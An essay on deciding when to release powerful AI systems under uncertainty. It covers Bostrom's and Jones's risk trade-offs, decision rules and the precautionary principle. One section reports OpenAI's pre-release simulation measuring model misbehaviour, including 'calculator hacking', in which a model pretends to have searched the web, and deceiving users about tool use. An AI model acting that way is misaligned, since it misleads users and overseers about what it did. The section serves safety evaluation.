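In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom criticises Bostrom for counting only people alive now. Haggstrom was surprised because Bostrom is known for arguing that the huge number of people who might live in the future makes preventing extinction overwhelmingly important.

A rough calculation shows how much the omission matters. The 8 billion people alive today have about 0.32 trillion years of life left in total without superintelligence, and would have 11.2 trillion if each lived another 1,400 years. Suppose that people not yet born would live 80 trillion years in total if humanity survived (8 billion people at a time for 10,000 years), and that a successful launch would not change that total. The cut-off is then 1 − 80.32/91.2, or about 12%. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, the cut-off falls to about 0.14%.

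An impersonal view can give a higher cut-off than this. If a successful launch also doubled the welfare of future people, the cut-off in the 10,000-year case would rise to 53%. But counting future people makes it far more valuable to reduce the danger before launching. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

Bostrom replies that he is working out what one moral view implies and leaving the impersonal view for other work. In discussion of the paper, he said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, though it might form part of a more plausible position. He added that voters and governments come closer to caring only about their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. This explains why the exercise is worth doing, but the 97% cut-off is still not a guide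 for anyone who gives future people substantial weight.

Existing people also want things that a count of healthy years leaves out. Haggstrom notes that he cares about future generations, and that this preference doesn't enter the calculation even though he is alive. He expects that most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked whether they would accept a substantial chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. Bostrom does discuss concern for others, but thinks it may roughly cancel out, because an old person might want a later launch for a grandchild's sake and the grandchild an earlier one for the grandparent's. That may be right for living relatives, but a wish for humanity to continue has no obvious counterpart favoring an earlier launch.

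Another objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom says that *x* could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The formula then gives the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies as to the certain death of 97% of people, if survivors live for 1,400 years in both cases. Average life expectancy is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years in each, which is more than 40, so both pass. Yet almost everyone would regard the second as an atrocity, even though about 240 million people would survive. For someone who cares even slightly about future generations, the gamble is worse, since it will probably leave nobody alive to have children.

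Bostrom replied that the model identifies when a launch raises life expectancy and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also argued that the two events can differ morally even if their welfare totals match. Killing a randomly chosen 97% of people gives everyone the same chance beforehand but leads to extreme inequality afterwards, and actively killing people may differ from allowing a technology to develop. These distinctions are reasonable, but each relies on something other than the sum of welfare, which supports the critics' claim that the sum alone cannot settle the matter. His more elaborate models face the same objection because they can still recommend a launch while a large risk remains.

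The model also has only two outcomes, long life for everyone or death for everyone. Bostrom observes that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human interests, might not kill everyone, so people could tolerate a higher chance of misalignment than of extinction. This holds only if the survivors' lives are worth living. If some outcomes are worse than death, they count as negative years and lower the acceptable risk.

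Bostrom points out several limits of the model. It excludes what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds, and treats the launch date as if someone could set it directly. He concludes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom thinks this lets Bostrom disown recommendations that readers will take from the paper anyway, and that a choice made on behalf of everyone would in any case need broad consent.

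### Jones's exchange rate between growth and survival

Bostrom's model measures both the benefit and the harm in years of life. If the benefit is higher income instead, an analyst has to decide how much extra income would justify a given risk of death. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) shows that the answer depends strongly on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines an AI system that raises consumption per person by 10% for every year people use it. Each year of use also carries a chance δ of ending humanity. A planner chooses the number of years, *T*. Consumption then rises to e^(0.1*T*) times its starting level, and humanity survives with probability e^(−δ*T*). To keep the model simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once.

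To compare them, he uses the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, written *v*(*c*). In the United States, economists put the value of a year of life at around $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v*(*c*) is roughly 6. Another year of AI costs δ × *v*(*c*) in expected loss of life and brings a gain of 10% in consumption. The planner should therefore continue until

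*v*(*c*) = 0.10/δ

If δ is 1%, the right-hand side is 10. The planner should keep using AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption instead of six.

How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of their next dollar if γ = 1, cuts it to a quarter if γ = 2, and cuts it to an eighth if γ = 3. Jones's results for an annual risk of 1% are as follows.

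| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Accepted chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times the starting level | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

With γ = 1, *v*(*c*) grows only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must rise about 55-fold (e⁴ ≈ 55) to move *v*(*c*) from 6 to 10. With γ = 2, *v*(*c*) equals 7*c* − 1, where *c* is 1 today, so it reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, or about 1.57. If the annual risk is 2%, the stopping point is 5. Since *v*(*c*) is already 6 for either value of γ, the planner should not use the AI at all.

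For any γ above 1, consumption can also raise utility only up to a ceiling. On Jones's figures for γ = 2, the ceiling is 7 units of utility a year, and an average American already has 6. Even immediate, unlimited wealth would then justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction. For γ = 3, the ceiling is 6.5 and the highest acceptable chance is about 8%.

The evidence doesn't settle which value to use. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of growth under existential risk, considers values from 0.7 to 2 and says this range comfortably covers the reasonable estimates. It also warns that this type of utility function ties people's prudence about extinction to their patience and their preference for equality between generations, so its results need cautious interpretation. Economists estimated these values from ordinary decisions, such as how much to save or work, and nobody knows whether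 they apply to a choice that could end humanity. Jones says he made up the annual risks of 1% and 2% to illustrate the trade-off.

The average also hides disagreement. With γ = 2, a person who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 times their own annual consumption. They would gain from using the AI even at a 2% annual risk, at which the average American would lose. A planner who sets one level of risk for everyone has to override one of them.

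Jones's results are otherwise cautious, but he finds that large risks can become acceptable, even with γ at 2 or more, if AI reduces mortality. The benefits are then "in the same units" as the danger, and they lose value much more slowly than extra consumption does. This explains most of the difference between Jones's 4% and Bostrom's 97%. Someone could accept both models and refuse to risk extinction for wealth, but accept a considerable risk for a much longer life.

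### Predicting misbehaviour before release

Developers can test some predictions about a model's everyday behaviour before they release it, though they can't test claims about 1,400-year lives. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) developed at OpenAI. The researchers take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove personal identifiers, and cut each conversation off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and another model grades it for misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the predicted rate of misbehaviour after release. Once the model is released, the researchers grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results.

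The researchers tested the method on four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The predictions covered 20 types of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and deceiving users about the use of tools. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the outcomes, though they had updated the method once after the model's release. For the earlier models, they reconstructed what they would have predicted.

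OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares simulated deployment with the company's usual evaluations, which use difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. For types of disallowed content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right 92% of the time about whether the frequency would rise or fall, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. Across all 20 types of misbehaviour, with the same minimum change, the simulation was right 84% of the time. The median error in its predicted rates was a factor of 1.5, so a typical prediction of 10 cases per 100,000 replies might correspond to a true rate of about 7 or 15.

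For GPT-5.4, the simulation did about as well overall as a simpler forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though the researchers had expected it to do better. The simulation was closer on 11 of the 20 types, but its average score was no better. Among the 11 types whose rates had changed substantially, it was closer on 8. Those types matter most for a release decision, but a developer can identify them only afterwards.

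The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, and estimate that a perfect copy of the environment would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. However, the method would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it.

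Errors of these sizes have very different effects on the invented decision. If the 10% chance of failure were a prediction that could be wrong by a factor of 1.5, the true chance would lie between about 7% and 15%. Broad release would still be the better choice, because it beats limited release whenever the chance of failure is below 25%. If the prediction could be wrong by a factor of 21, the true chance could exceed 25% even if the predicted chance were only 1.2%.

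The simulation cannot supply that 10%, because it estimates how often common misbehaviour occurs. OpenAI says it can't measure behaviour that appears in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happened once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million, yet a service with a billion conversations a month would produce about a hundred such failures a month. The predictions also assume that people will use the new model much as they used the old one, and that graders can recognise deception, which often depends on reading the model's reasoning. The rate of a misbehaviour also doesn't measure the harm from each case. A hundred false claims to have searched the web may do users almost no harm, while one useful answer to an attacker could lead to deaths.

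Outside researchers have less useful data. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's private data. Predictions from the public data still identified the better-behaved of two models about 64% of the time, so a reviewer can roughly check a company's claims without its cooperation.

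For rare disasters, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose in *Dark Speculation* that one team write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, and that insurance underwriters separately estimate the probability and cost of each. The accounts are needed, they argue, because analysts cannot give probabilities to harms they haven't thought of, and tend to judge future dangers by the worst past ones. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta.

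Detailed scenarios make assumptions easier to challenge, and they can reduce exaggerated fears as well as draw attention to ignored risks. But insurers can't check their estimates for an unprecedented AI disaster against past cases, as they can with thousands of past fires, so their figures may look better founded than they are.

### From output to welfare

The benefits need evidence too, and AI developers often cite how much more people produce with AI. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks commits, or saved changes to a project's code, by more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compares developers who started using AI tools with similar developers who had not, before and after the change. Tools that complete a programmer's lines raised commits by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive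 coding agents and 180% with agents that work largely on their own.

Much less of this work reached users. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer works, the 180% rise in coding activity led to 50% more projects but only 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in the number of new apps but no rise in total use.

They explain the gap by human bottlenecks, since people still have to decide what to build, check it and persuade others to use it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In a standard economic model with that elasticity and equal weight on each kind of effort, a 180% increase in AI's contribution raises output by about 24% if human effort stays the same, and even an unlimited increase raises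 it by only 26%.

Suppose the developer in the invented case based its estimate of benefits on the rise in coding activity, but should have used the rise in software releases, which was only a sixth as large. The 110,000 QALYs gained from broad release would shrink to about 18,000, while the 10,000 lost by 500 people would stay the same. At a 10% chance of failure, broad release would be worth about −12,500 QALYs. If the gain from limited release also shrank to a sixth, limited release would still be worth about 4,000.

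Downloads are also an imperfect measure of welfare. Fixing a security flaw can protect millions of people without attracting new users, and a company's internal software never appears in an app store. New apps may also serve people better than the ones they replace without increasing total use. And the results describe software "thus far", so firms may yet remove some of the bottlenecks. The study gives good reason not to assume that welfare rises in proportion to the amount of code, but it does not show that the extra code was worthless.

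### Cluelessness about the long run

Any such estimate has to stop at some point, and the effects of a release continue after it. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman out of pity. Hitler is one of her descendants. Lenman argues that most acts have very far-reaching effects because they change who is born, and those people go on to act and have children of their own. The effects anyone can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total. If the total decides what is right, we have almost no idea which acts are right.

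Consequentialists can reply that they should choose by expected value, and that unforeseeable effects cancel out. On this view, the woman's descendants might have included a tyrant, but they were just as likely to include someone who stopped one. Lenman objects that having no idea which of two outcomes is likelier is different from having evidence that they are equally likely.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves defends the reply for some cases but not for others. If you help a stranger across a road, you may change when people later meet and have children, but you have no more reason to expect a disaster from helping than from walking on. Greaves thinks it is reasonable to treat such effects as cancelling out. The effects of giving money to a charity that saves lives in poor countries are harder to assess. The gift may affect the size of the population, and there are serious arguments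 both that this would be good in the long run and that it would be bad. The arguments on the two sides are not symmetrical, so they may not balance.

The release of a powerful AI model resembles the charity more than the road. Wide access might spread wealth and scientific knowledge for generations, but it might also speed up a race that ends badly. Suppose the long-run effect of broad release in the invented case is either a gain or a loss of 1 million QALYs. If both are equally likely, the expected value stays at 70,000. If the chance of a gain is 45%, the expected value falls to −30,000, and at 55% it rises to 170,000. This ten-point difference changes the expected value by 200,000 QALYs, nearly three times the net benefit the developer has measured.

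Greaves suggests that in cases like this, a reasonable person may have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The developer would then report a range of expected values, from −30,000 to 170,000 QALYs, and the comparative welfare test could not determine whether to deploy without a rule for choosing within that range. Counting only existing people would shorten the period that matters, but even the next fifty years contain many effects that nobody can predict.

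Another response is to focus on outcomes whose long-run importance is easier to judge, such as human extinction or an irreversible loss of control. This helps only if the developer can tell whether a release makes those outcomes more or less likely. Cluelessness doesn't favour withholding the model over releasing it, since withholding it also changes who is born and what they go on to do.

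## Choosing a decision rule when the probabilities are uncertain

A developer that cannot settle on one probability still has to choose between its options. Decision theorists agree that the first step is to rule out dominated options, which nobody has a reason to choose. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, call an option dominated if another option does at least as well in every possible situation and better in at least one. This step rules out none of the options in the invented case. Broad release does best if the safeguards hold, and withholding does best if they fail. Limited release does better than withholding if the safeguards hold and better than broad release if they fail.

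Dominitz and Manski think there are reasonable ways to choose among the remaining options, but no single best way. The table shows the results of applying four decision rules to the original figures, in thousands of QALYs.

| Rule | Figure compared | Broad release | Limited release | Withholding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Average result at a 10% chance of failure | +70 | +34 | 0 | Broad release |
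| Maximin | Worst result | −200 | −20 | 0 | Withholding |
| Minimax regret | Largest shortfall from the best option | 200 | 60 | 100 | Limited release |
| Highest minimum expected value | Lowest average result for any chance of failure from 5% to 50% | −50 | +10 | 0 | Limited release |

Maximin selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here it selects withholding, the only option in the table that cannot lead to a loss. It would do so even if the chance of failure were one in a billion, because it does not use probabilities.

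Minimax regret compares each option with the best one available in the same situation and chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. If the safeguards hold, limited release falls 60 short of broad release, and withholding falls 100 short. If they fail, broad release falls 200 short of withholding, and limited release falls 20 short. The rule therefore chooses limited release, whose largest shortfall is 60, compared with 100 for withholding and 200 for broad release. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that people sometimes confuse this rule with maximin. The two agree only in special cases. Under minimax regret, a missed benefit counts as much as a loss of the same size.

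The last rule requires a range of probabilities instead of a single one. At a 50% chance of failure, the expected value is −50 for broad release and +10 for limited release. These are each option's lowest expected values in the range, so limited release ranks higher under this rule. A developer and a regulator who agree on every number could still disagree about the release if they use different rules.

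### The case for expected value

Over many separate decisions, choosing the highest expected value is very likely to produce the most welfare. If 100 developers faced the invented choice and each had an independent 10% chance of its safeguards failing, broad release would produce less total welfare than limited release only if more than 25 developers' safeguards failed, which is extremely unlikely. But frontier developers make few such decisions, and they use similar safeguards, so one failure makes others more likely. A large enough catastrophe would also prevent any later decisions that could offset the loss.

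Another argument for maximising expected utility also applies to single decisions. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they had assigned probabilities to the possible situations and were maximising expected utility. One condition is that a person comparing two options should ignore any situation in which both lead to the same result. On this view, someone who refuses to state a probability still acts as if they had one. A developer that wants to maximise expected welfare but chooses limited over broad release is acting as if the chance of failure were above 25%.

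The rule is also easier to use than it first appears, because the developer only needs to know whether the chance of failure is above or below the 25% threshold.

The evidence may be too poor even for that. Ziosi and colleagues note that loss of control over AI has no relevant historical record, and that numerical risk scores can create a false sense of precision. The margin for error that the EU code of practice requires should cover improvements in a model after testing, tests that miss some of what it can do, and safeguards that people get around. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often omit such margins. In the invented case, doubling the estimate to 20% would leave broad release ahead, while tripling it to 30% would favour limited release, and nothing in the case shows which margin is right.

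Expected value can also make a decision depend on tiny chances of enormous losses. Suppose broad release also has a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. If the 320 billion years of life that people alive today have left count as QALYs, the expected loss is 320,000 QALYs, and the value of broad release drops from +70,000 to −250,000. Broad release would pass when compared with withholding only if the chance of extinction were below about one in 4.6 million, and no existing test can distinguish one in a million from one in ten million. Similarly, a one-in-a-million chance that the model would prevent extinction could justify almost any ordinary harm.

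Some people ignore probabilities below a cut-off so that remote possibilities don't dominate a decision. But applying the cut-off to one release at a time lets small risks accumulate, as they did with the ten companies that each stayed under a regulator's limit.

### Giving worse outcomes more weight

Even if the probabilities are reliable, broad release has the same expected value as a guaranteed gain of 70,000 QALYs, yet many people would prefer the guarantee. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) thinks this preference can be rational. In her view, besides knowing how good and how likely each outcome is, a person has to decide how far to trade a nearly certain decent result for a small chance of a much better one.

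Her rule, called risk-weighted expected utility, includes a risk function, *r*, for this attitude. For an option with two possible outcomes,

value = worse outcome + *r*(*p*) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

where *p* is the chance of the better outcome. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. A cautious person uses a function such as *p*², which gives the improvement less weight than its probability. At a 90% chance that the safeguards hold, the weight is 0.81. Broad release is then worth −200 + 0.81 × 300 = 43, and limited release is worth −20 + 0.81 × 60 = 28.6. With *p*³, the weight falls to 0.729, and limited release moves ahead by 23.7 to 18.7.

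Buchak uses an exponent of 2.5, between these two, in an invented climate example. Without limits on emissions, there is a 5% chance of a disaster worth −10,000 to future people and a 95% chance of a gain of 500. Limits reduce the chance of disaster to 1% but eliminate the gain. The expected values are −25 without limits and −100 with them, so an expected value maximiser rejects the limits. With an exponent of 2.5, the worst 5% of outcomes receive 12% of the weight, and the limits become the better choice.

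In the release decision, broad release still scores slightly higher than limited release under the same exponent, by 30.5 to 26.1. However, the chance of failure above which limited release scores higher falls from 25% to about 11%, so an estimate of 10%, which seemed comfortably low, is now just below the threshold.

A developer also has to decide whose attitude to risk to use. Buchak proposes that anyone choosing for another person should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude, unless they know that the person feels differently. Her example is a driver who finds that the rear seat belts in a shared car are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off without belts, but not to make them late by getting the belts repaired. As a speculative limit on reasonable caution, she suggests giving the worse half of the possible outcomes about five times as much weight as the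 better half, which is close to the function with an exponent of 2.5.

Buchak admits that she cannot explain why people who miss a benefit should have a weaker complaint than people who suffer a loss. This matters for AI because some of the missed benefits may be lives. A patient who dies while a useful model is withheld has a stronger complaint than a passenger who arrives late.

### Working with a range of probabilities

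Risk-weighted utility still requires a probability for each outcome. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a choice that suggests people treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because anyone who thought red was less likely there than in the first urn would have to think black was more likely.

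Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that fits this behaviour. A person works out the expected value of each option for every probability they consider defensible, finds the lowest value for each option, and chooses the option whose lowest value is highest:

choose *a* to maximise min E*ₚ*[*W*(*a*)], with *p* in the set of defensible probabilities

Neither form of release becomes more valuable as the chance of failure rises, so in the invented case only the top of the range matters. The rule selects broad release if the highest defensible chance is below 25%, limited release if it is between 25% and about 67%, and withholding if it is higher. A developer that uses the rule therefore needs good reasons for the upper limit it chooses. The rule is the same as maximising expected value when the range is a single number, and the same as maximin when the range runs from 0%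 to 100%.

The objection is that the rule depends only on the most pessimistic estimate in the range, so one very pessimistic adviser could determine the decision. The rule gives the same answer for a range of 5% to 50% as for one of 49% to 50%, although the first includes much more optimistic estimates.

Minimax regret gives some weight to the optimistic end of the range. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) applies it to a doctor who must choose between monitoring a patient and operating, knowing only a range for the probability that the patient is ill. If the operation removes the disease, the doctor should compare the midpoint of the range with the probability at which the two treatments are equally good. The same comparison works for broad and limited release, which are equally good at 25%. For a range of 5% to 50%, the midpoint is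 27.5%, so the rule selects limited release. For a range of 5% to 40%, the midpoint is 22.5%, so it selects broad release, while Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule still selects limited release.

But minimax regret can change its answer because of an option that nobody wants. An unrestricted release, for example, might gain 250 if its safeguards hold and lose 3,000 if they fail. At a 10% chance of failure, its expected value is −75, so it fails even the basic welfare test. Adding it to the original table nevertheless raises the best possible result from 100 to 250. The largest regret is then 210 for limited release and 250 for withholding, while it remains 200 for broad release. The developer would therefore switch from limited to broad release. This violates a standard consistency condition, described in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025), that an acceptable option should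 stay acceptable when other options are removed.

Stewart explores a different approach that considers trade-offs first and precaution second. It starts with a rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi that keeps every option with the highest expected value for at least one defensible probability. With a range of 5% to 50%, broad release qualifies below 25% and limited release above it. Withholding is eliminated because it is best only above 67%. The developer then applies a cautious rule to the two remaining options, and both maximin and Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule select limited release. This order prevents caution from leading the developer to an option that is inferior at every probability it takes seriously.

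### Outcomes nobody has listed

All these rules assume that the list of situations is complete. This is doubtful for AI, since a new model may fail in a way that nobody has thought of. Dominitz and Manski suggest giving each situation a weight between 0 and 1 for how seriously the chooser takes it as a possibility. These weights don't have to add up to 1, so the chooser can give a weight to "something else" without reducing the others.

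With minimax regret, the chooser multiplies each regret by the weight of its situation. If failure of the safeguards had a weight of 0.25 and success a weight of 1, the largest weighted regret of broad release would fall from 200 to 50, below the 60 for limited release. Weighting works badly with maximin because a weight of zero, which is supposed to mean that a situation is impossible, turns every result in that situation into zero. In the invented case, declaring failure impossible would give all three options a minimum of zero, so maximin would no longer distinguish between them.

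For an unlisted outcome, the chooser also needs a limit on how bad each option could be. Suppose the unlisted outcome has a weight of 0.1, the listed failure has its full weight of 1 again, and broad release could do up to 5,000 worse than withholding in the unlisted case. If limited release could do up to 2,000 worse, its weighted regret is 200 and the rule selects withholding, whose largest regret is 100. If limited release could do only up to 500 worse, the rule selects it instead. The decision then depends on whether vetting users and keeping the power to shut off access would contain a failure the developer did not foresee. Dominitz and Manski admit that people may find it hard to choose a weight for such an outcome.

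### Weak and strong precaution

Governments and courts usually discuss caution in terms of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that differ widely in strength. The most influential version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version is weak because it rejects one excuse for inaction without specifying what to do. A developer could accept it, take the chance of failure seriously, and still choose broad release for its expected value.

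The Wingspread statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, is much stronger. It calls for precautionary measures when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established how it causes harm, and it puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. In the invented case, the developer could not show that either form of release was safe, since both rely on safeguards with a 10% chance of failing. The statement might permit limited release if that counts as a precautionary measure, but the developer has to withhold the model if it must prove safety first.

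Boyer-Kassem, in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017), distinguishes between using the principle to select an action, to regulate how people make decisions, and to set a standard of evidence. The Rio Declaration's version mainly regulates how people make decisions, while the Wingspread Statement's version also sets a standard of evidence. People who disagree about the precautionary principle may therefore be arguing about different things.

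### When maximin is reasonable

Maximin is the simplest way to turn strong precaution into a decision rule. The economist John Harsanyi criticized it in 1975 with the example of a New Yorker who has a dull, badly paid job and is offered an excellent one in Chicago, but would have to fly there. The plane might crash and kill them, so maximin requires staying in New York, however safe flying is. Following such a rule would make ordinary life impossible. Buchak also rejects maximin, because it gives no weight to the chance that things go well.

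In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner answers Harsanyi's objection by restricting maximin to a small class of decisions. He takes three conditions from John Rawls: the people deciding have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee, and the other options could have unacceptable results. Gardiner adds that the feared outcomes must be realistic. Harsanyi's traveller knows that crashes are very rare and cares a lot about the better job, so the restricted rule does not apply to his choice.

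It doesn't apply to the invented release either. The developer may well lack reliable probabilities, since it chose its 10% figure without evidence. But few people would say they care little about a net gain of 100,000 years of healthy life. The possible loss of 200,000 QALYs is terrible, equal to about 5,000 deaths of people with 40 healthy years ahead of them, but governments accept risks of that size in other areas.

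A system that might cause human extinction fits Gardiner's conditions for using maximin better. The probabilities are unreliable, and almost everyone would find the outcome unacceptable. Whether people care little about the gains, as Gardiner also requires, depends on what the gains are. In Jones's model, when extra consumption loses value quickly, even unlimited wealth justifies only a limited chance of extinction, which supports this condition. Bostrom's 1,400-year lives don't support it, because many people would care a great deal about living that long. Two people can therefore agree about the danger but disagree about maximin because they expect different benefits.

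The requirement of realism is also open to dispute. According to Hopster, scholars of the precautionary principle agree that precaution is justified only against realistic possibilities. They agree less about how to tell these from far-fetched ones. One person may accept a plausible mechanism, while another asks for evidence that something similar has happened. *There is no core to precaution* objects to Gardiner's whole approach, arguing that careful people, such as navigators, follow many different practices that no single formula can capture.

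Even when the conditions hold, the developer has to apply maximin to actual levels of welfare. The table records differences from withholding, so withholding always scores zero, even when it leads to harm. For example, the table could include another situation, in which attackers use a rival's model and the public loses 300 if defenders lack the new model but only 50 if they have it through either form of release. The table would record this as a gain of 250 from releasing, and maximin would still select withholding. In actual losses, the worst outcomes are −200 for broad release, −50 for limited release and −300 for withholding, so maximin selects limited release. Expected value and minimax regret give the same ranking on either scale.

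### Precautions that carry their own risks

The best-known criticism of strong precaution makes a related point. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the principle threatens to paralyse decision-makers by "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". Allowing a medicine may kill patients who react badly, but banning it may kill patients who needed it, so a rule that excludes any option with a possible serious harm would exclude both. Sunstein thought people overlook this problem because they consider only some of the dangers. For instance, an AI developer that fears misuse of its model might overlook attacks that the model would have helped to prevent.

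Sunstein kept a limited form of precaution. He proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for possible catastrophes to which people cannot assign probabilities, and later developed it into a catastrophic-harm version of the precautionary principle. In these cases, regulators should accept a large margin of safety, but achieve it at the lowest cost and watch for new risks created by the precaution. If the developer trusts its 10% estimate, this principle does not apply to the invented release. If it has no estimate it trusts and counts a loss of 200,000 QALYs as a catastrophe, limited release is the natural choice. That option removes nine tenths of the worst loss and gives up 60,000 QALYs if the safeguards hold. Withholding would remove the last tenth but give up another 40,000.

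The philosopher Daniel Steel offers a more general answer to the charge of paralysis in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He requires precautions to be proportional, which for him means consistent and efficient. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also rule it out. Anyone applying the principle has to state how serious a harm must be and how strong the evidence must be, then check the precaution itself against the same standard. Efficiency means choosing the precaution with the lowest cost among those that pass.

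Steel's method works for the release at some thresholds but not others. One version requires precaution against any plausible loss above 150,000 QALYs, counting a missed benefit as a loss. Broad release could lose 200,000, so it requires a precaution. Limited release could miss 60,000 and withholding could miss 100,000, so both pass as precautions, and efficiency favours limited release. If the threshold were 50,000, the possible loss from each of the three options would exceed it. Steel would conclude that this version cannot justify any of them and that the developer needs a different version.

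This answers Sunstein's claim that strong precaution always forbids everything, but it doesn't settle who sets the threshold. A developer could choose one that produces the result it wants. The answer also depends on counting missed benefits. If the developer counted only losses relative to withholding, withholding would pass at every threshold. That result may reflect a bias towards the status quo rather than a real difference in danger.

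### Peterson's theorem and the replies

In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), Martin Peterson argued that precise versions of strong precaution contradict other principles that most people accept. Stewart has since proved similar results from weaker assumptions.

One version requires people to reject the option with the higher chance of catastrophe, and to treat both as acceptable if the chances are equal. Suppose two releases each have a 1% chance of catastrophe. The first also has a 60% chance of a large benefit and a 39% chance of a small one, and the second has those two chances reversed. This version makes both releases acceptable, which contradicts the principle that, everything else being equal, a worse result should be less likely. Under that principle, only the first release is acceptable.

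An advocate of precaution could reply that benefits should break such ties. Peterson therefore also considered a weaker version, under which people reject an option only if it is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to lead to an equally bad catastrophe, and the chances are not negligible. This version conflicts with the idea that a large enough improvement in other outcomes can sometimes make up for such an increase in the probability of catastrophe, because someone who holds both views would have to both reject and accept the same option.

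Boyer-Kassem objected that Peterson's assumptions do not fit the cases where people want to use the principle. Advocates use it when they can't compare probabilities, and many deny that ordinary benefits can ever offset a catastrophe. Steel added that there is no principled way to say which improvement would exactly balance an increase in danger.

Stewart's version weakens these replies because it allows for probabilities and values that people cannot compare, and it doesn't require an exact balance. A contradiction follows if, in even one pair of options, the option with a sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe is acceptable. If a rise from 1% to 2% counts as sufficient, an advocate of this version would have to choose a useless AI model with a 1% chance of catastrophe over a model that cured most cancers but had a 2% chance, and would have to do the same whatever the benefit. Some people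 would accept that if the catastrophe were extinction, but it is much harder to accept if the catastrophe is the loss of 200,000 QALYs.

The theorem is a good objection to giving absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe, but not to other forms of caution. Buchak points out that her rule satisfies Peterson's conditions as long as moving probability from a bad outcome to a good one always makes an option better. A person can give bad outcomes several times the weight of good ones and still let a large enough benefit compensate for a risk.

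### The dispute over precaution and AI

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. It starts from the precautionary principle in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration and notes that treaties and courts have since applied precaution to public health, chemicals and biotechnology. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to states' duty to take reasonable care. That duty applies where there are plausible indications of risk, even if the scientific evidence is insufficient. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights relied partly on the principle in finding that Romania had violated people's rights by failing to assess the dangers of an industrial site. The paper concludes that the right to life requires states to regulate AI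 before anyone has proved that it threatens humanity.

When critics ask for proof first, advocates of precaution quote Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations, who said on behalf of small island states during the 1991 climate negotiations, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." This is the strongest part of their case, because waiting for conclusive evidence makes sense only if people can still act once they have it, and by then an AI system might be beyond human control.

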